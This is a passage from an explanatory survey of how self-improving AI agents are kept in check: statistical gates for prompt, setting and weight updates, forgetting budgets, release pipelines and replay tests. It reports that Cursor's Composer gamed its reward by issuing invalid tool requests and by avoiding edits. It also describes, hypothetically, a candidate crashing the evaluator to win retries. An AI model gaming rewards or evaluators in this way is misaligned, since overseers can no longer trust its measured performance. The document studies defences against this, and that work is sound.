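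In one experiment, ZayxShawn planted a harmful instruction in the prompt, so that removing it would be a large improvement. Over five runs with each of the two larger models, greedy acceptance promoted three or more changes per run on average, and 30–42% of those promotions were false. PACE promoted only the real improvement. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, both rules raised accuracy by 57 points. With the 3-billion-parameter model, PACE raised it by 74 points and greedy acceptance by 54, but the greedy results varied too much for five runs to establish a difference in the average. PACE also used about 18% fewer test questions, because it stopped early when the evidence was clear.

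With a milder planted instruction, PACE's caution led to a smaller gain. PACE gained 14 points and made no false promotions, while greedy acceptance gained 18 points, but 17% of its promotions were false.

In the other experiment, there was no large improvement to find, and the agents' answers varied randomly between runs. Greedy acceptance made 13–21 promotions per run, 72–100% of them false according to the audit. This lowered the smallest model's accuracy by 4.9 points but did not lower the largest model's. PACE made at most one promotion across the three runs with each model, and accuracy stayed within about a point of its starting level. Results were similar on another set of maths problems and on multiple-choice science questions.

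The experiments strongly support requiring more evidence than a higher score, but they give less support to PACE's particular test. A paired test with a fixed number of questions did equally well in the first experiment and almost as well in the second. The main practical benefit of PACE's running score is that testing can stop early. The evidence comes from prompt edits in one model family, and an audit of 120 questions will itself mislabel some small changes.

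### One error budget for the whole run

An operator may want a limit on the chance of even one false promotion over an agent's lifetime. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, provide one by dividing a fixed error budget among all the tests. If the total is $\delta$, the $k$th test can receive

$$\alpha_k = \frac{\delta}{k(k+1)}$$

These shares add up to $\delta$ however many tests there are. The chance of at least one false promotion cannot exceed the sum of each test's chance of one, so it stays below $\delta$. The tests don't need to be independent, but each must be valid given everything that happened before it.

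Later candidates need stronger evidence. With a total budget of 5% and PACE's multipliers, the requirement rises like this:

| Test number | Share of the error budget | Straight wins needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 10 |
| 2 | 0.83% | 12 |
| 10 | 0.045% | 19 |
| 100 | 0.0005% | 31 |

The hundredth candidate gets a share about 5,000 times smaller than the first, but it needs only about three times as many straight wins, because each win multiplies the evidence.

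With this budget, the statistical guarantee depends on the journal. Wu and colleagues require the system to record each test and reserve that test's share of the budget before seeing any results. Failed and interrupted tests count too, and a restart must not reset the counter. Otherwise, a candidate that crashed the evaluator whenever it was losing could get unlimited retries. The system also has to check that the version it installs is the one it tested.

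The main experiment used a simple numerical task in which the true quality of every setting was known. The system made 40 proposals in each of 2,000 runs. A quick screen on eight paired examples made at least one false promotion in 76.5% of runs. The full gate made none and raised final success from 75.8% to 77.7%, but used about 8.9 times as many paired tests. A gate with a separate 5% limit for each candidate also made no false promotions and reached the same success rate with slightly less testing. On a harder version of the task, which required more precise answers, the full gate's extra testing brought no benefit, because the quick screen also made no false promotions and reached the same success rate.

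In simulations with random effects, the shared budget reduced the proportion of runs with a false promotion from 3–4% to 0.2% or less. Nearly all of the false promotions it prevented were of changes that had no effect, rather than harmful ones. The stricter gate also led to lower final performance in all four settings. In one of them, it accepted 5.0 useful changes per run instead of 5.4 and needed 7,135 paired tests instead of 5,960. A candidate with a gain of 0.10 had a 29% chance of passing with a 5% limit, but a 4.6% chance with the tenth test's share of the budget. The shared budget is worth using only if a false promotion has serious consequences.

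Wu and colleagues also ran the whole procedure on an image classifier, with 25,000 paired draws per decision. The gate accepted a retrained model that gained 11.9 points. It then rejected a second candidate that gained 0.4 points on the development images but showed no gain on the confirmation images.

### SEA: a gate for an unlimited stream of edits

*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) builds on the Statistical Gödel Machine. Its system, SEA, keeps the language model fixed and changes the prompts, settings and tools around it. SEA's gate for edits covers three settings of a coding agent: how long the agent may read before it must edit a file, how many steps it may take in total, and the written advice on strategy.

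When the agent proposes an edit, the gate first checks that the edit would change something and that some error budget remains. It may then try the candidate on one task the agent is known to be able to do, and it stops if the result is poor. Otherwise it runs the incumbent and the candidate on the same tasks, in separate copies of the files and with the same random seeds. A seed is the starting number for a program's random choices, so sharing it reduces differences due to chance.

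The $k$th test receives this share of the total error budget $\delta_0$:

$$\delta_k = \frac{\delta_0}{Z\,k\,\log^2(k+1)}, \qquad Z \approx 3.39$$

The first version of the Statistical Gödel Machine used a schedule that required the maximum number of tests to be set in advance. SEA's schedule needs no maximum, because the constant $Z$ makes the shares of an endless series add up to $\delta_0$. With a budget of $\delta_0 = 5\%$, the first test receives about 3.1% and the tenth about 0.026%.

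The gate then calculates a cautious estimate of the gain. It takes the lower end of an error bar around the average difference in reward, which runs from 0 to 1, and subtracts a correction:

$$\text{LCB} = \text{lower end of error bar} - \varepsilon\,W_1, \qquad \text{accept if } \text{LCB} \geq -0.02$$

If the estimate is too low, the gate returns "no solution found" and the incumbent stays. This means the evidence is too weak to accept the edit, not that the edit is bad.

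The gate applies this correction because an edit can change the data later used to judge it. For example, if the shop's agent starts to write shorter replies, customers may send more follow-up questions, and a gain measured on the old mix of emails may not last. The Wasserstein distance, $W_1$, is the average distance the incumbent's rewards would have to move to match the candidate's. Suppose the lower end of the error bar is a gain of 0.03 and $W_1$ is 0.20. With $\varepsilon$ at its default of 0.1, the gate subtracts 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.02, leaving 0.01, which is enough to pass. The gate also widens the error bar if the incumbent's own results have been drifting.

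The value of $\varepsilon$ should reflect how strongly edits affect future data, but the operator has to choose it by hand. SEA cannot estimate it with a guarantee while running. Sengupta says that the individual statistical tools have proofs but their combination does not. It is still an open question whether the error limit holds when the agent's own edits change its data.

The acceptance threshold of −0.02 also weakens the guarantee, because an edit can pass even if it may reduce the average reward by up to 0.02. One such loss is harmless, but 10 would add up to 0.20. Wu and colleagues cite earlier work on medical prediction software that studied this kind of gradual decline, which it called bio-creep.

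### What SEA's experiments show about the gate

Sengupta tested SEA on 52 real software problems from SWE-bench Verified. With OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as the model, a control version with all the algorithms switched off solved 29 problems and the full suite solved 34. With GLM 5.2, the control solved 24 and the full suite solved 28. These gains are not evidence for the edit gate, because Sengupta switched it off in those runs to save time. A round with the gate took about 90 minutes, compared with about seven for the rest of the suite.

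In a separate run with only the gate switched on, the agent solved 36 problems, the most in the study. According to the event log, the gate accepted no edits, so the agent ran with the control's settings throughout. The seven-problem difference from the control's 29 must therefore be due to chance. The full suite's gains of five and four problems are smaller, and each is based on a single pair of runs, so they may be due to chance as well.

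The published settings help explain why nothing passed. Even if the first comparison had used all 52 problems, the error bar would have been about ±0.48 around the measured gain. After the correction, an edit would have needed to raise the average reward by at least 0.5. A realistic change to a step limit or a few lines of advice is unlikely to do that. SEA shows how to combine an error budget with a record of every decision, but it has not yet shown that its gate can let a useful edit through.

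### The price of strict gates

The best direct comparison comes from Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*. They tested greedy acceptance, PACE, two versions of the Statistical Gödel Machine and their own gate, TRUST. The agents could change their reasoning, memory and workflow over 30 rounds. The experiments covered two language models and three benchmarks, two of question answering and one of programming, with five runs for each combination. The gates used 200 validation examples, and 300 other examples measured the true effect. The averages across the six combinations are:

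| Gate | Promotions that were not improvements | Improving candidates promoted | Final gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 46% | 51% | 23.6 |
| PACE | 1% | 8% | 22.4 |
| Statistical Gödel Machine, Hoeffding test | 0% | 0.6% | 2.8 |
| Statistical Gödel Machine, Bernstein test | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| TRUST | 3% | 14% | 24.8 |

Almost half of the greedy gate's promotions were not improvements, yet it finished ahead of PACE in four of the six combinations because it also accepted about half of the real improvements, and these outweighed the damage. PACE accepted only one in 12 of the real improvements but reached a similar final score, probably because the largest improvements are the easiest to detect. The greedy agents' scores fell by an average of 5.0 points from an earlier peak, which customers of a live agent would notice, while scores under PACE hardly fell at all.

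The two versions of the Statistical Gödel Machine were far too strict for 200 examples, making only three promotions between them across all their runs. Both used less sensitive tests than the betting test in Wu and colleagues' revised paper, so the result does not rule out that a shared budget could work with a better test.

TRUST limits the expected share of promotions that are bad, rather than the chance of any bad promotion. Each promotion relaxes the standard for later candidates, so after nine promotions the same portion of the budget allows up to ten times the error rate. A language model also reads each proposal and assigns more of the budget to promising ones. Poor assignments can waste the budget, but the limit on the expected share of bad promotions still holds.

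TRUST's formal guarantee is weak, however. With the settings in the experiments, it allows an average of up to 30% of promotions to reduce performance by 10 points or more each. The guarantee also depends on an allowance for reused questions, and Gao and colleagues have no method for finding the right value from data. TRUST's measured results were much better than its guarantee, so it is a promising but unproven compromise.

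### When no good update gets through

A gate can accept only what the agent proposes. Cai and colleagues prove limits on the chance that generation and validation together produce a good update. Here, a good update is one that meets their two requirements: enough improvement on failed tasks and limited change on the others. Suppose the agent makes $N$ independent proposals, each with probability $P$ of being good. Let $P^+$ be the smaller probability that a proposal meets the requirements by more than the measurement error, and let $\beta$ be the chance that any of the error bars is wrong. If the system always adopts one of the candidates that pass, then

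$$(1-\beta)\left[1-(1-P^+)^N\right] \;\leq\; P(\text{good update}) \;\leq\; 1-(1-P)^N$$

With 10 proposals, $P$ at 10%, $P^+$ at 4% and $\beta$ at 5%, the chance of a good update is between 32% and 65%. No gate can exceed the upper limit, because about a third of the time none of the 10 proposals is good. Adding proposals raises both limits if the error bars stay as narrow and reliable as before. Adding test examples raises only the lower limit, by bringing $P^+$ closer to $P$.

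The distinction matters when an agent stops improving. Cai and colleagues generated 288 proposals for an agent that writes data-analysis code. When they later tested the proposals on separate tasks, about a third appeared to meet the requirements, with large uncertainty. The original gate, which used 48 validation tasks for each group of proposals, had accepted only two.

One rejected proposal gained an estimated 14.6 points from tasks that the agent used to fail, but the lower end of the error bar was 3.8, below the required 5. Further runs supported a real overall gain of at least 5.6 points on the tasks used to check it. A better proposer would not have helped, because this change was already good and there was too little evidence for the gate to accept it.

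Confirming an improvement takes more test runs as the agent gets better, because the remaining gains are smaller. Cai and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, halving the distance to a perfect score at least doubles the minimum number of test runs that their theorem requires. In the testing plan they show to be sufficient, each sample size roughly quadruples when the distance halves. With a fixed testing budget, the gate will therefore eventually reject most real improvements, even if the agent keeps finding them.

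## Gating changes to a model's weights: STABLE and CLAP

Most of the gates so far check changes to prompts, settings or code. A change to the model's weights needs further checks, because one update can damage abilities its designers never meant to change. STABLE, a research system, limits how much earlier learning each update may erase. CLAP, a release process for business agents, checks the data before training and tests the finished adapter inside the application that will use it.

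### What a weight update can damage

A person can read a new text rule before approving it, but can't tell from an adapter's weights how the model will behave. *Recursive Self-Editing* (Zhang and Li, 2026) partly addresses this problem with SelfWrite, a system in which the model writes a short program that builds each change to its weights, without ordinary training. The program might compare the model's internal activity on maths problems it got wrong and problems it got right, then remove the difference from a few layers. An auditor can read, rerun or revert the program, but reading it shows only how the model built the change, and finding out what the change does still takes testing.

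Weight updates also interact. Merging an adapter makes it a permanent part of a model by adding its changes to the model's own weights. Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026), in *Audit Before You Merge*, merged four public adapters, for maths, code, general language and medicine, into one Llama model. Accuracy on GSM8K maths problems fell from 70.7% to 60.3%, and accuracy on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, fell from 62.8% to 44.5%. Adding each adapter at half strength kept the maths score at 70.5%, but the programming score still fell to 56.1%. *HiP-LoRA* (2026) reduces the problem during training by limiting how far an adapter may move the most sensitive parts of the weights. This cut the average loss after one kind of merge from 13.8 points to 4.7.

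Faulty adapters make the damage worse. Aharon and colleagues checked whether each of 80 randomly sampled public adapters belonged to exactly the right version of the base model and changed the weights by more than a negligible amount. Only 7.5% passed both checks. In a controlled comparison, the GSM8K loss rose from 9.2 to 21.7 points, and a single adapter built for an older version of Llama accounted for nearly all of the increase. Both checks take little compute, so a system can run them before any performance tests.

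Even a sound adapter can behave differently once merged, because the computer rounds the combined weights. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) required merged and unmerged copies of a model to agree on at least 99% of 3,406 test prompts, and to differ by at most two percentage points on each of three main results. Only 3 of 51 trained models met this standard. A gate should therefore test the merged weights that users will get. Because merging adds the adapter's change to the model's weights, a controller that repeats a merge after a crash adds the same change twice.

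The third problem is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training erases earlier learning. It affects SEAL, the system that STABLE builds on, which *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes. In SEAL, a model reads a passage and writes a self-edit, here a list of statements that follow from the passage. The system trains an adapter on these statements, then tests the model with questions about the passage without showing it the text. To teach the model to write better self-edits, the system tries five for each of 50 passages, keeps the one that leads to the best answers, and trains the model to write more like it. After two rounds, accuracy reached 47.0%, compared with 39.7% before the model was taught this way and 33.5% after training on the passages alone. But SEAL had no gate to prevent forgetting, and when the researchers applied eight self-edits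 in a row, accuracy on the earlier passages gradually declined.

### A forgetting budget for each merge

Hoy and Celik (2025), in *STABLE*, add such a gate. Each merge is a candidate, and the operator sets a budget, $\varepsilon$, for how much forgetting it may cause. The gate measures forgetting, $f$, on anchor questions, which are questions about passages the model learned in earlier edits. The first edit has no anchors, so the gate starts work with the second. It accepts a merge in full only if

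$$f \leq \varepsilon$$

The operator chooses one of three measures of forgetting. The first is the drop in exact-match accuracy. If $A$ is the share of anchor questions the model answers correctly, then

$$f_{\text{EM}} = \max(0,\; A_{\text{before}} - A_{\text{after}})$$

Despite the name, another language model judges whether each answer matches the correct one, so the wording can differ. This measure comes closest to what the operator cares about, but it needs a set of old questions with known answers and can't detect losses those questions don't cover.

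The second measure is the increase in bits, which tracks confidence. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. If $p(x_t)$ is the probability it gave to the $t$th token of its own answer, and the answer has $T$ tokens, then

$$b = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log_2 p(x_t), \qquad f_{\text{bits}} = \max(0,\; b_{\text{after}} - b_{\text{before}})$$

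A model that gives each of its tokens a probability of one half scores 1 bit per token, and a less confident model scores higher. A budget of 0.08 bits allows the typical probability to fall to about 95% of its earlier level. Each model's score is based on the probabilities it gives its own answers, so a merge that makes the model confidently wrong can pass.

The third measure is KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence, which tracks how far the merged model's behaviour has moved from the earlier model's. The merged model writes an answer, and the gate compares the probabilities that the two models give to each token in it:

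$$f_{\text{KL}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \bigl[\log_2 p_{\text{after}}(x_t) - \log_2 p_{\text{before}}(x_t)\bigr]$$

A budget of 0.7 bits allows the merged model to give its own tokens, typically, up to about 1.6 times the probability that the earlier model would have given them. KL divergence can be measured without knowing the correct answers, but it counts every change in behaviour, including the ones the operator wants.

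If a merge exceeds the budget, the gate tests weaker versions before rejecting it. Suppose the shop's model answers 90 of 100 anchor questions correctly, and merging a new adapter reduces this to 80. The loss of 10 points exceeds a budget of 7. The gate multiplies the adapter's changes by a scale between 0.1 and 1, starting with the midpoint, 0.55. If the loss is now only 4 points, it tries 0.775 next, and it continues halving the interval for up to five tests. The gate merges the adapter at the largest scale that passed. If no tested scale stays within the budget, it rejects the merge.

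STABLE's gate checks only for losses, so an adapter that teaches the model nothing will pass easily, and one that the gate has scaled down may no longer teach what it should. SelfWrite's gate, by contrast, checks only for gains. In each round, Zhang and Li tested eight candidates on the same 500 hidden maths problems, with four answers to each, and merged the one with the largest gain, however small. Over five rounds, four edits passed, including one that gained 0.10 points, or two more correct answers out of 2,000. Accuracy rose by 2.50 points on the gate's problems, from 73.95% to 76.45%, but by only 1.45 points on a separate test set. Reusing the gate's problems for every choice probably explains part of the difference. Both sets contained only maths, so the results do not show whether the model lost other abilities.

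### What the three measures achieved

Hoy and Celik tested STABLE on Qwen2.5-7B, the same model that SEAL used for its passages, with questions in the style of SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark. Each run applied eight edits in sequence, and each setting had 12 runs, which gives 84 gate decisions. They tried two budgets for each measure. The last column of the table compares the final model with the unedited one on all eight passages:

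| Measure | Budget | Accepted in full | Scaled down | Rejected | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 7 points | 43 | 41 | 0 | +5.0 points |
| Exact match | 10 points | 51 | 33 | 0 | +4.1 points |
| Bits | 0.08 per token | 34 | 50 | 0 | +2.7 points |
| Bits | 0.06 per token | 23 | 59 | 2 | +1.8 points |
| KL divergence | 0.7 per token | 60 | 15 | 9 | +1.9 points |
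| KL divergence | 0.5 per token | 42 | 25 | 17 | −2.5 points |

Hoy and Celik add up the changes over the eight passages. With the better budget for each measure, the total gains are 0.397 for exact match, 0.216 for bits and 0.154 for KL divergence. They describe the 0.397 gain as a 40% improvement, but it is an average of 5 points per passage.

The ranking of the three measures is uncertain because the reported standard errors imply that each final average could easily be off by 2 or 3 points, about the size of the gaps between the measures. The exact-match gate also uses very few questions at first. If each passage has about five, as in SEAL's data, the gate tests the second edit on only five anchor questions. Losing one answer is then a 20-point drop, so budgets of 7 and 10 points both allow no loss. In the experiment, the two budgets produced the same counts at that step.

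A larger gap is the lack of a run that merged the same edits without a gate. The results show that a gated model can perform better after eight edits than before them, but not that the gate reduced forgetting. SEAL gained about 14 points from learning a single passage, which suggests that much of the possible benefit is lost over a sequence of edits, either through forgetting or because the gate weakened the adapters.

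The case for KL divergence comes from *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025), which found that the divergence between the original and retrained models, measured on the new task, predicted how much the model would forget. A simple curve explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition experiment and 71% in language models. A gate could therefore estimate forgetting without testing the model on old questions. But *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.52, or about 27% of the variation. STABLE's results also suggest caution. The final models under the 10-point exact-match budget and the 0.5-bit KL budget had moved almost equally far from the original, by 1.457 and 1.458 bits per token, yet the first gained 4.1 points and the second lost 2.5. KL divergence is a useful warning sign but a poor substitute for testing old abilities directly.

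The budget also limits each merge but not the total change across the sequence. With a limit of 0.7 bits per merge, the final model had moved 1.56 bits from the original. An operator can guard against this drift by comparing each candidate with a fixed early version as well as with the incumbent.

### From training data to a release record

STABLE judges an adapter after training, but bad data can spoil the adapter and the test together. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *CLAP*, therefore start their checks with the data. Their agents look up contracts, answer questions about business documents and help with routine processes, and the experiments use data from an unnamed manufacturer. An adapter goes through five stages:

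1. The system checks the data. It blocks training if the same example appears in the training and held-out sets, and sends an example for repair if its source document does not contain the expected answer. The developers also had to clean up labels such as "6,076.97, proportion of total raw material procurement", where a value had slipped into the name of the quantity.
2. During training, the system monitors KL divergence, reward and the length of answers, and stops if they become abnormal.
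3. An offline gate compares the candidate with the incumbent on held-out examples.
4. The system replays stored cases through the real application, including its document search, with the candidate installed.
5. The system decides whether to promote the adapter, release it to a small share of users (a canary release), hold it, reject it or roll back. It records the decision with the dataset version, training settings, adapter file, test results and every case that got worse.

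If $M$ is the incumbent and $M'$ the candidate, the basic rule allows promotion when

$$\text{quality}(M') \geq \text{quality}(M) \quad \text{and} \quad \text{risk}(M') \leq \tau$$

Quality includes accuracy on held-out examples, while risk can include factual errors, KL divergence, delays and serious regressions. The limit $\tau$ depends on the application. An update only has to match the existing quality, whereas some of the gates described earlier require an improvement.

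Li and colleagues trained adapters on five batches of data, each with about 360 training examples and 100 held-out ones. On average, the overall score rose by 0.0098, the pass rate by 0.0240, and evidence accuracy (whether the model cites the right evidence) by 0.0280. Across the 500 held-out examples, that is about 12 more passes and 14 more correct pieces of evidence. Invented content fell from 2.6% to 1.8%.

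The results varied between batches. The overall score fell by 0.0101 on batch 1 and 0.0006 on batch 2, and rose by 0.0076, 0.0183 and 0.0336 on the other three. The first two adapters therefore fail the promotion rule. The developers say such adapters could be held, repaired, retrained or given a canary release. Checking each batch separately is sensible, since a customer whose documents resemble batch 1 gains nothing from an improvement on batch 5. But the rule doesn't allow for random variation, and a loss of 0.0006 on 100 examples is far too small to distinguish from chance.

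The clearest refusals came from a separate experiment with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to each question and trains the model towards the better-scoring ones. All five batches passed the checks on their data, but KL divergence peaked between 168 and 6,712 during training, on the training log's own scale, and the system held back all five adapters. Reward had risen in two of the batches, so a gate that checked only reward might have released those two adapters.

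The replay used 100 cases from batch 5 and a model with 3 billion parameters. With document search but no adapter, the agent got every core field right in 71 cases and cited the right document and page in 25. With an adapter trained for use with document search, these figures rose to 78 and 45, but the 95th-percentile response time also rose, from 3.8 to 4.6 seconds. Without document search, the agent found no correct values, with or without the adapter, yet nearly all its answers had the right format, so a test of format alone would have missed the failure. The replayed adapter was not one of the five behind the average gains, so the experiments support the separate stages but do not follow one adapter through the whole process to release.

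### Testing a candidate on the job

Replaying stored cases is easy when the work is reading documents, but a robot's actions change what it sees next, so its candidate updates need fresh trials. *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Robo-COP, a system that tests each update while the robot works. A language model plans tasks, and a second model, called the policy, moves the arm. A controller starts training a new policy when the robot has collected enough useful experience. Training always starts from the original weights and uses all the collected data, which avoids stacking one merge on another. A new policy may still lack a skill that an earlier update added, so the gate checks for that too.

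The candidate gets a trial of up to 25 task attempts, and the robot can fall back on the old policy when the candidate fails. The candidate passes only if the overall success rate is no more than 10 points below its recent level and no skill added by an earlier update has declined by more than 10 points, counting only skills the robot has used often enough to judge. A language model also reviews the records to check that the candidate itself performed the skills it trained for, since the old policy may have completed the task. The system discards a candidate that takes part in fewer than five attempts.

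On ten simulated tasks, Robo-COP reached 73.8% success in held-out tests. A version that trained after every 30 attempts and adopted each new policy without a check reached 65.8%, and a version that never changed its policy reached 64.8%. Robo-COP's gate rejected 5 of 12 candidate policies. The version that trained on a fixed schedule lacked both the controller and the gate, so the eight-point difference measures their combined effect. Each version had only one learning run per task, and chance made a large difference. On the four tasks where Robo-COP ended with its original policy, it still beat the version that never changed its policy by an average of 5.5 points.

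The gate let some apparent regressions through. Robo-COP adopted an update on six tasks, and on three of them the success rate ended 6, 14 and 18 points lower than under the unchanged policy. The short trial is a likely reason. Its 25 attempts give only a rough estimate of the success rate, so a candidate that lowers the true rate by 10 points has roughly an even chance of passing the first requirement. On a real robot, average success over three tasks rose from 38.3% to 50.0%, but the whole gain came from one task, where successes rose from 7 to 14 out of 20.

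Robo-COP also has to keep its memory consistent with its weights. If the old policy often dropped cups, the memory may contain a note to grasp cups another way, and the planner would then never try the new policy's grasp, even though it works. A rejected candidate's failures also leave warnings that do not apply to the restored policy. Whether an update is accepted or rejected, the system marks such advice as unverified.

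### Frequent retraining in a live product

Cursor trained its coding model Composer from live use and released a new version as often as every five hours (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, March 2026). In each cycle, the system collected billions of tokens from users' sessions, turned users' reactions into rewards and adjusted the weights. It then ran the new version on tests, including Cursor's own CursorBench, and deployed it if there were no significant regressions. This differs from an agent updating its own weights for one customer, because Cursor's engineers ran the process and the model was shared.

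In live comparisons between versions, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. The company does not state the scores needed to pass its tests or how many versions failed them. At the fastest pace, it could release about 1,750 versions a year, so a lenient test could allow the same gradual decline as SEA's acceptance threshold.

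The training also rewarded unwanted behaviour. Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid request to a tool, such as a malformed command to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, because this avoided a penalty. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. Cursor's tests before release checked for regressions in performance, but its engineers discovered the fall in edits only by monitoring live use. They then changed the reward.

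## Testing a repair against what already worked: the Self-Healing Harness and AutoRefine

A repair can break something that already worked. Suppose the shop's agent sends a refund to the wrong customer, then writes itself a rule to ask for an order number before doing anything else. The rule prevents that mistake, but the agent now asks for an order number even when someone only wants to know the opening hours. A gate can catch such damage with protected cases, which are tasks the agent already handled well. The system re-runs them with the candidate installed and checks whether any now fail.

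Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026) built a system around this test in *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*. The system, which they call the Harness, is a layer of software around an ordinary agent. The model's weights stay fixed, and the agent changes only a set of written rules, which average 348 characters.

### Detect, notice, heal and validate

The Harness works in four stages. To detect trouble, an evaluation service scores every turn the agent takes, from 0 to 1, for progress on the task and for coherence. A low score early in a long task may mean only that the work is unfinished, so the Harness follows the trend. It reacts when ten turns pass without a gain of 0.02 and the best score is still below 0.5, or when the score falls more than 0.15 below its best. It then scores the latest turn on whether it used the right tool and whether it gave that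 tool the right inputs. If either score is below 0.5, the Harness saves the session for later replay. Otherwise it reports the trend to the agent but doesn't save the session.

In the notice stage, the Harness leaves a note in a workspace outside the conversation. The agent sees a short index of notes and rule files and chooses which to open. To heal, the agent reads the note, inspects the faulty turn and writes a candidate rule. The Harness then validates the rule, usually by replaying saved sessions with the rule installed, and decides whether to keep it.

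Unlike the shop's adapter version 8, which answered no customers before its promotion, a candidate rule in the Harness takes effect immediately, because one form of the test requires the rule to be in use. Validation determines only whether the rule is kept, so a bad rule can do damage during its trial.

The agent can write rules, sort them by topic and retire them. It has no tool for editing the evaluator, the gate, the saved sessions or the promotion record. The promotion record lists the case, measure and gain behind each decision. The admission test covers only new rules, although retiring an old one also changes the agent's behaviour.

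### The admission rule

For each candidate, the Harness replays at most three sessions with the same kind of failure and at most two protected cases. Let $\Delta_j(i)$ be the change in measure $j$ on case $i$, from the score recorded in the original session to the score in the replay. The rule stays only if

$$\Delta_{\text{target}}(i) \geq 0.05 \ \text{ for at least one failure case } i$$

$$\Delta_j(i) > -0.05 \ \text{ for every replayed case } i \text{ and every measure } j$$

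The target is the task's own success check if one is available, and otherwise the measure the rule is meant to improve. The second condition takes priority. If the order-number rule raises the score on the refund session by 0.30 but lowers it by 0.06 on the opening-hours session, the Harness rejects the rule.

The Harness saves a session only when something in it went wrong, and protects the measures on which that session still scored well. For example, a session in which the agent chose the wrong tool but stayed coherent can be used to protect coherence. Because sessions in which everything went right are never saved, the gate would detect the damage to opening-hours questions only if a session about opening hours had earlier gone wrong in some other way.

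Chance can also affect the comparison with recorded scores, because the Harness does not re-run the old rules alongside the new one. Suppose, as an extreme case, that an agent completes each task half the time at random, the store holds three of its failures and two of its successes, and the candidate rule has no effect. At least one failure will turn into a success in 88% of tests, and at least one success will turn into a failure in 75%. Both will happen in 66% of tests, and the useless rule will look like a repair that broke something else. In another 22%, only failures will change, and the rule will pass. Real agents may vary much less, but Tayebati and colleagues did not repeat any replays to see whether the verdicts agreed.

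### When replay is impossible

Some sessions are impractical to replay. On Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, the system would have to rebuild the whole computing environment for every candidate. For these sessions, the Harness runs a forward trial, applying the rule and monitoring the next three sessions. It keeps the rule if the failure does not recur, or if the share of sessions with the failure falls by at least 0.05.

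This is a much weaker test. It has no protected cases, so it cannot detect whether a rule breaks something that already worked, and the three sessions may be easier than the earlier ones. If the Harness has no record of how often the failure used to occur, it defaults to 100%, so one clean session out of three is enough to pass. A useless rule against a failure that actually occurs in half of all sessions would then pass 88% of the time. In the Terminal-Bench runs, the forward trial promoted all 70 rules that the agents proposed.

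### What happened to 2,306 proposals

The study used three benchmarks. AppWorld has 168 tasks in simulated everyday apps, the Terminal-Bench sample has 10 tasks, and τ²-bench has two sets of customer-service conversations, 50 for an airline and 114 for a shop. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5. Each model ran all four task sets with and without the Harness, giving 16 matched pairs, with four attempts at every task.

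The agents proposed 2,306 rules, and the Harness promoted 1,244 of them:

| How the Harness decided | Promoted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | 420 | 383 |
| Forward trial | 824 | 679 |
| Total | 1,244 | 1,062 |

Of the 383 rules that failed in replay, 211 (55%) improved the failure that prompted them but made a protected case worse. In one case, the task completion score fell by 0.60. The other 172 did not improve the original failure. A gate that tested only the original failure would have accepted all 631 rules that improved it, including the third that made a protected case worse.

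The study therefore gives good reason to test repairs on other cases, though chance variation could account for some of the 211. The true number of harmful repairs could also be higher, since two protected cases cover very little of an agent's work. Two thirds of the promoted rules went through the forward trial and were never tested on a protected case.

The effect on the agents' work was modest. The main measure was a task-completion score from 0 to 1, with partial credit for unfinished tasks. The score was higher with the Harness in all 16 pairs, but the confidence interval for the gain excludes zero in only two. With GPT-5.6 Terra on AppWorld, the score rose from 0.701 to 0.723, and the share of tasks fully completed at the first attempt rose from 1.8% to 5.4%. With Claude Sonnet 5 on the retail conversations, the score rose from 0.669 to 0.701. Gains in all 16 pairs would be very unlikely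 if the Harness had no effect, so a small average benefit is plausible even though most individual results are uncertain. But the agents were tested on the same stream of tasks they learned from, so the scores do not show whether the rules would help with new tasks.

Running the agents cost \$177 without the Harness and \$304 with it, or 1.72 times as much. Writing repairs accounted for \$93 of the extra \$127. The delay was a bigger problem than the expense because the agent waits for its scores after every turn. Attempts took from two to almost nine times as long according to the times for the separate runs, although the paper's summary gives a range of 1.7 to 7. That delay could be acceptable for a shop that answers emails overnight, but not for a live chat service.

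### Would the agents have done as well without the gate?

We can't tell from the Harness study, because it compares agents with the whole Harness to agents without any of it. The Harness also gives an agent notes about its mistakes, more turns and more text to work from, any of which could have produced the gains.

Tayebati and colleagues designed the missing comparison but did not run it. In it, every rule would take effect as soon as the agent wrote it, and everything else would stay the same, including a later check on the whole rule set. The 211 rejections can't replace this experiment, because some of those rules might have been harmless in live use, and admitting even one would have changed the agent's later failures and the rules it wrote in response.

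Other studies do compare gated with ungated learning. *GRASP* (Moll, Corbeil and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that write short instructions for themselves while working with simulated hospital records. Its gate re-runs up to 18 tasks that the agent had failed and up to 18 that it had passed. It accepts a change only if the new instructions fix more tasks than they break and fail no more of the previously passed tasks than the current instructions do. The gate also re-runs the current instructions on the same tasks, which avoids the Harness's problem with old scores. With this system, the open model gpt-oss-120b's score rose from 40.6% to 88.8%. When the agent kept every instruction it wrote, it did no better than with no instructions.

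Moll and colleagues added the gate to five other learning methods. Each method improved on familiar kinds of task but not on new kinds, so the gate alone did not explain GRASP's result. They attribute the difference to GRASP's small library, in which the agent can revise or remove old instructions as well as add new ones.

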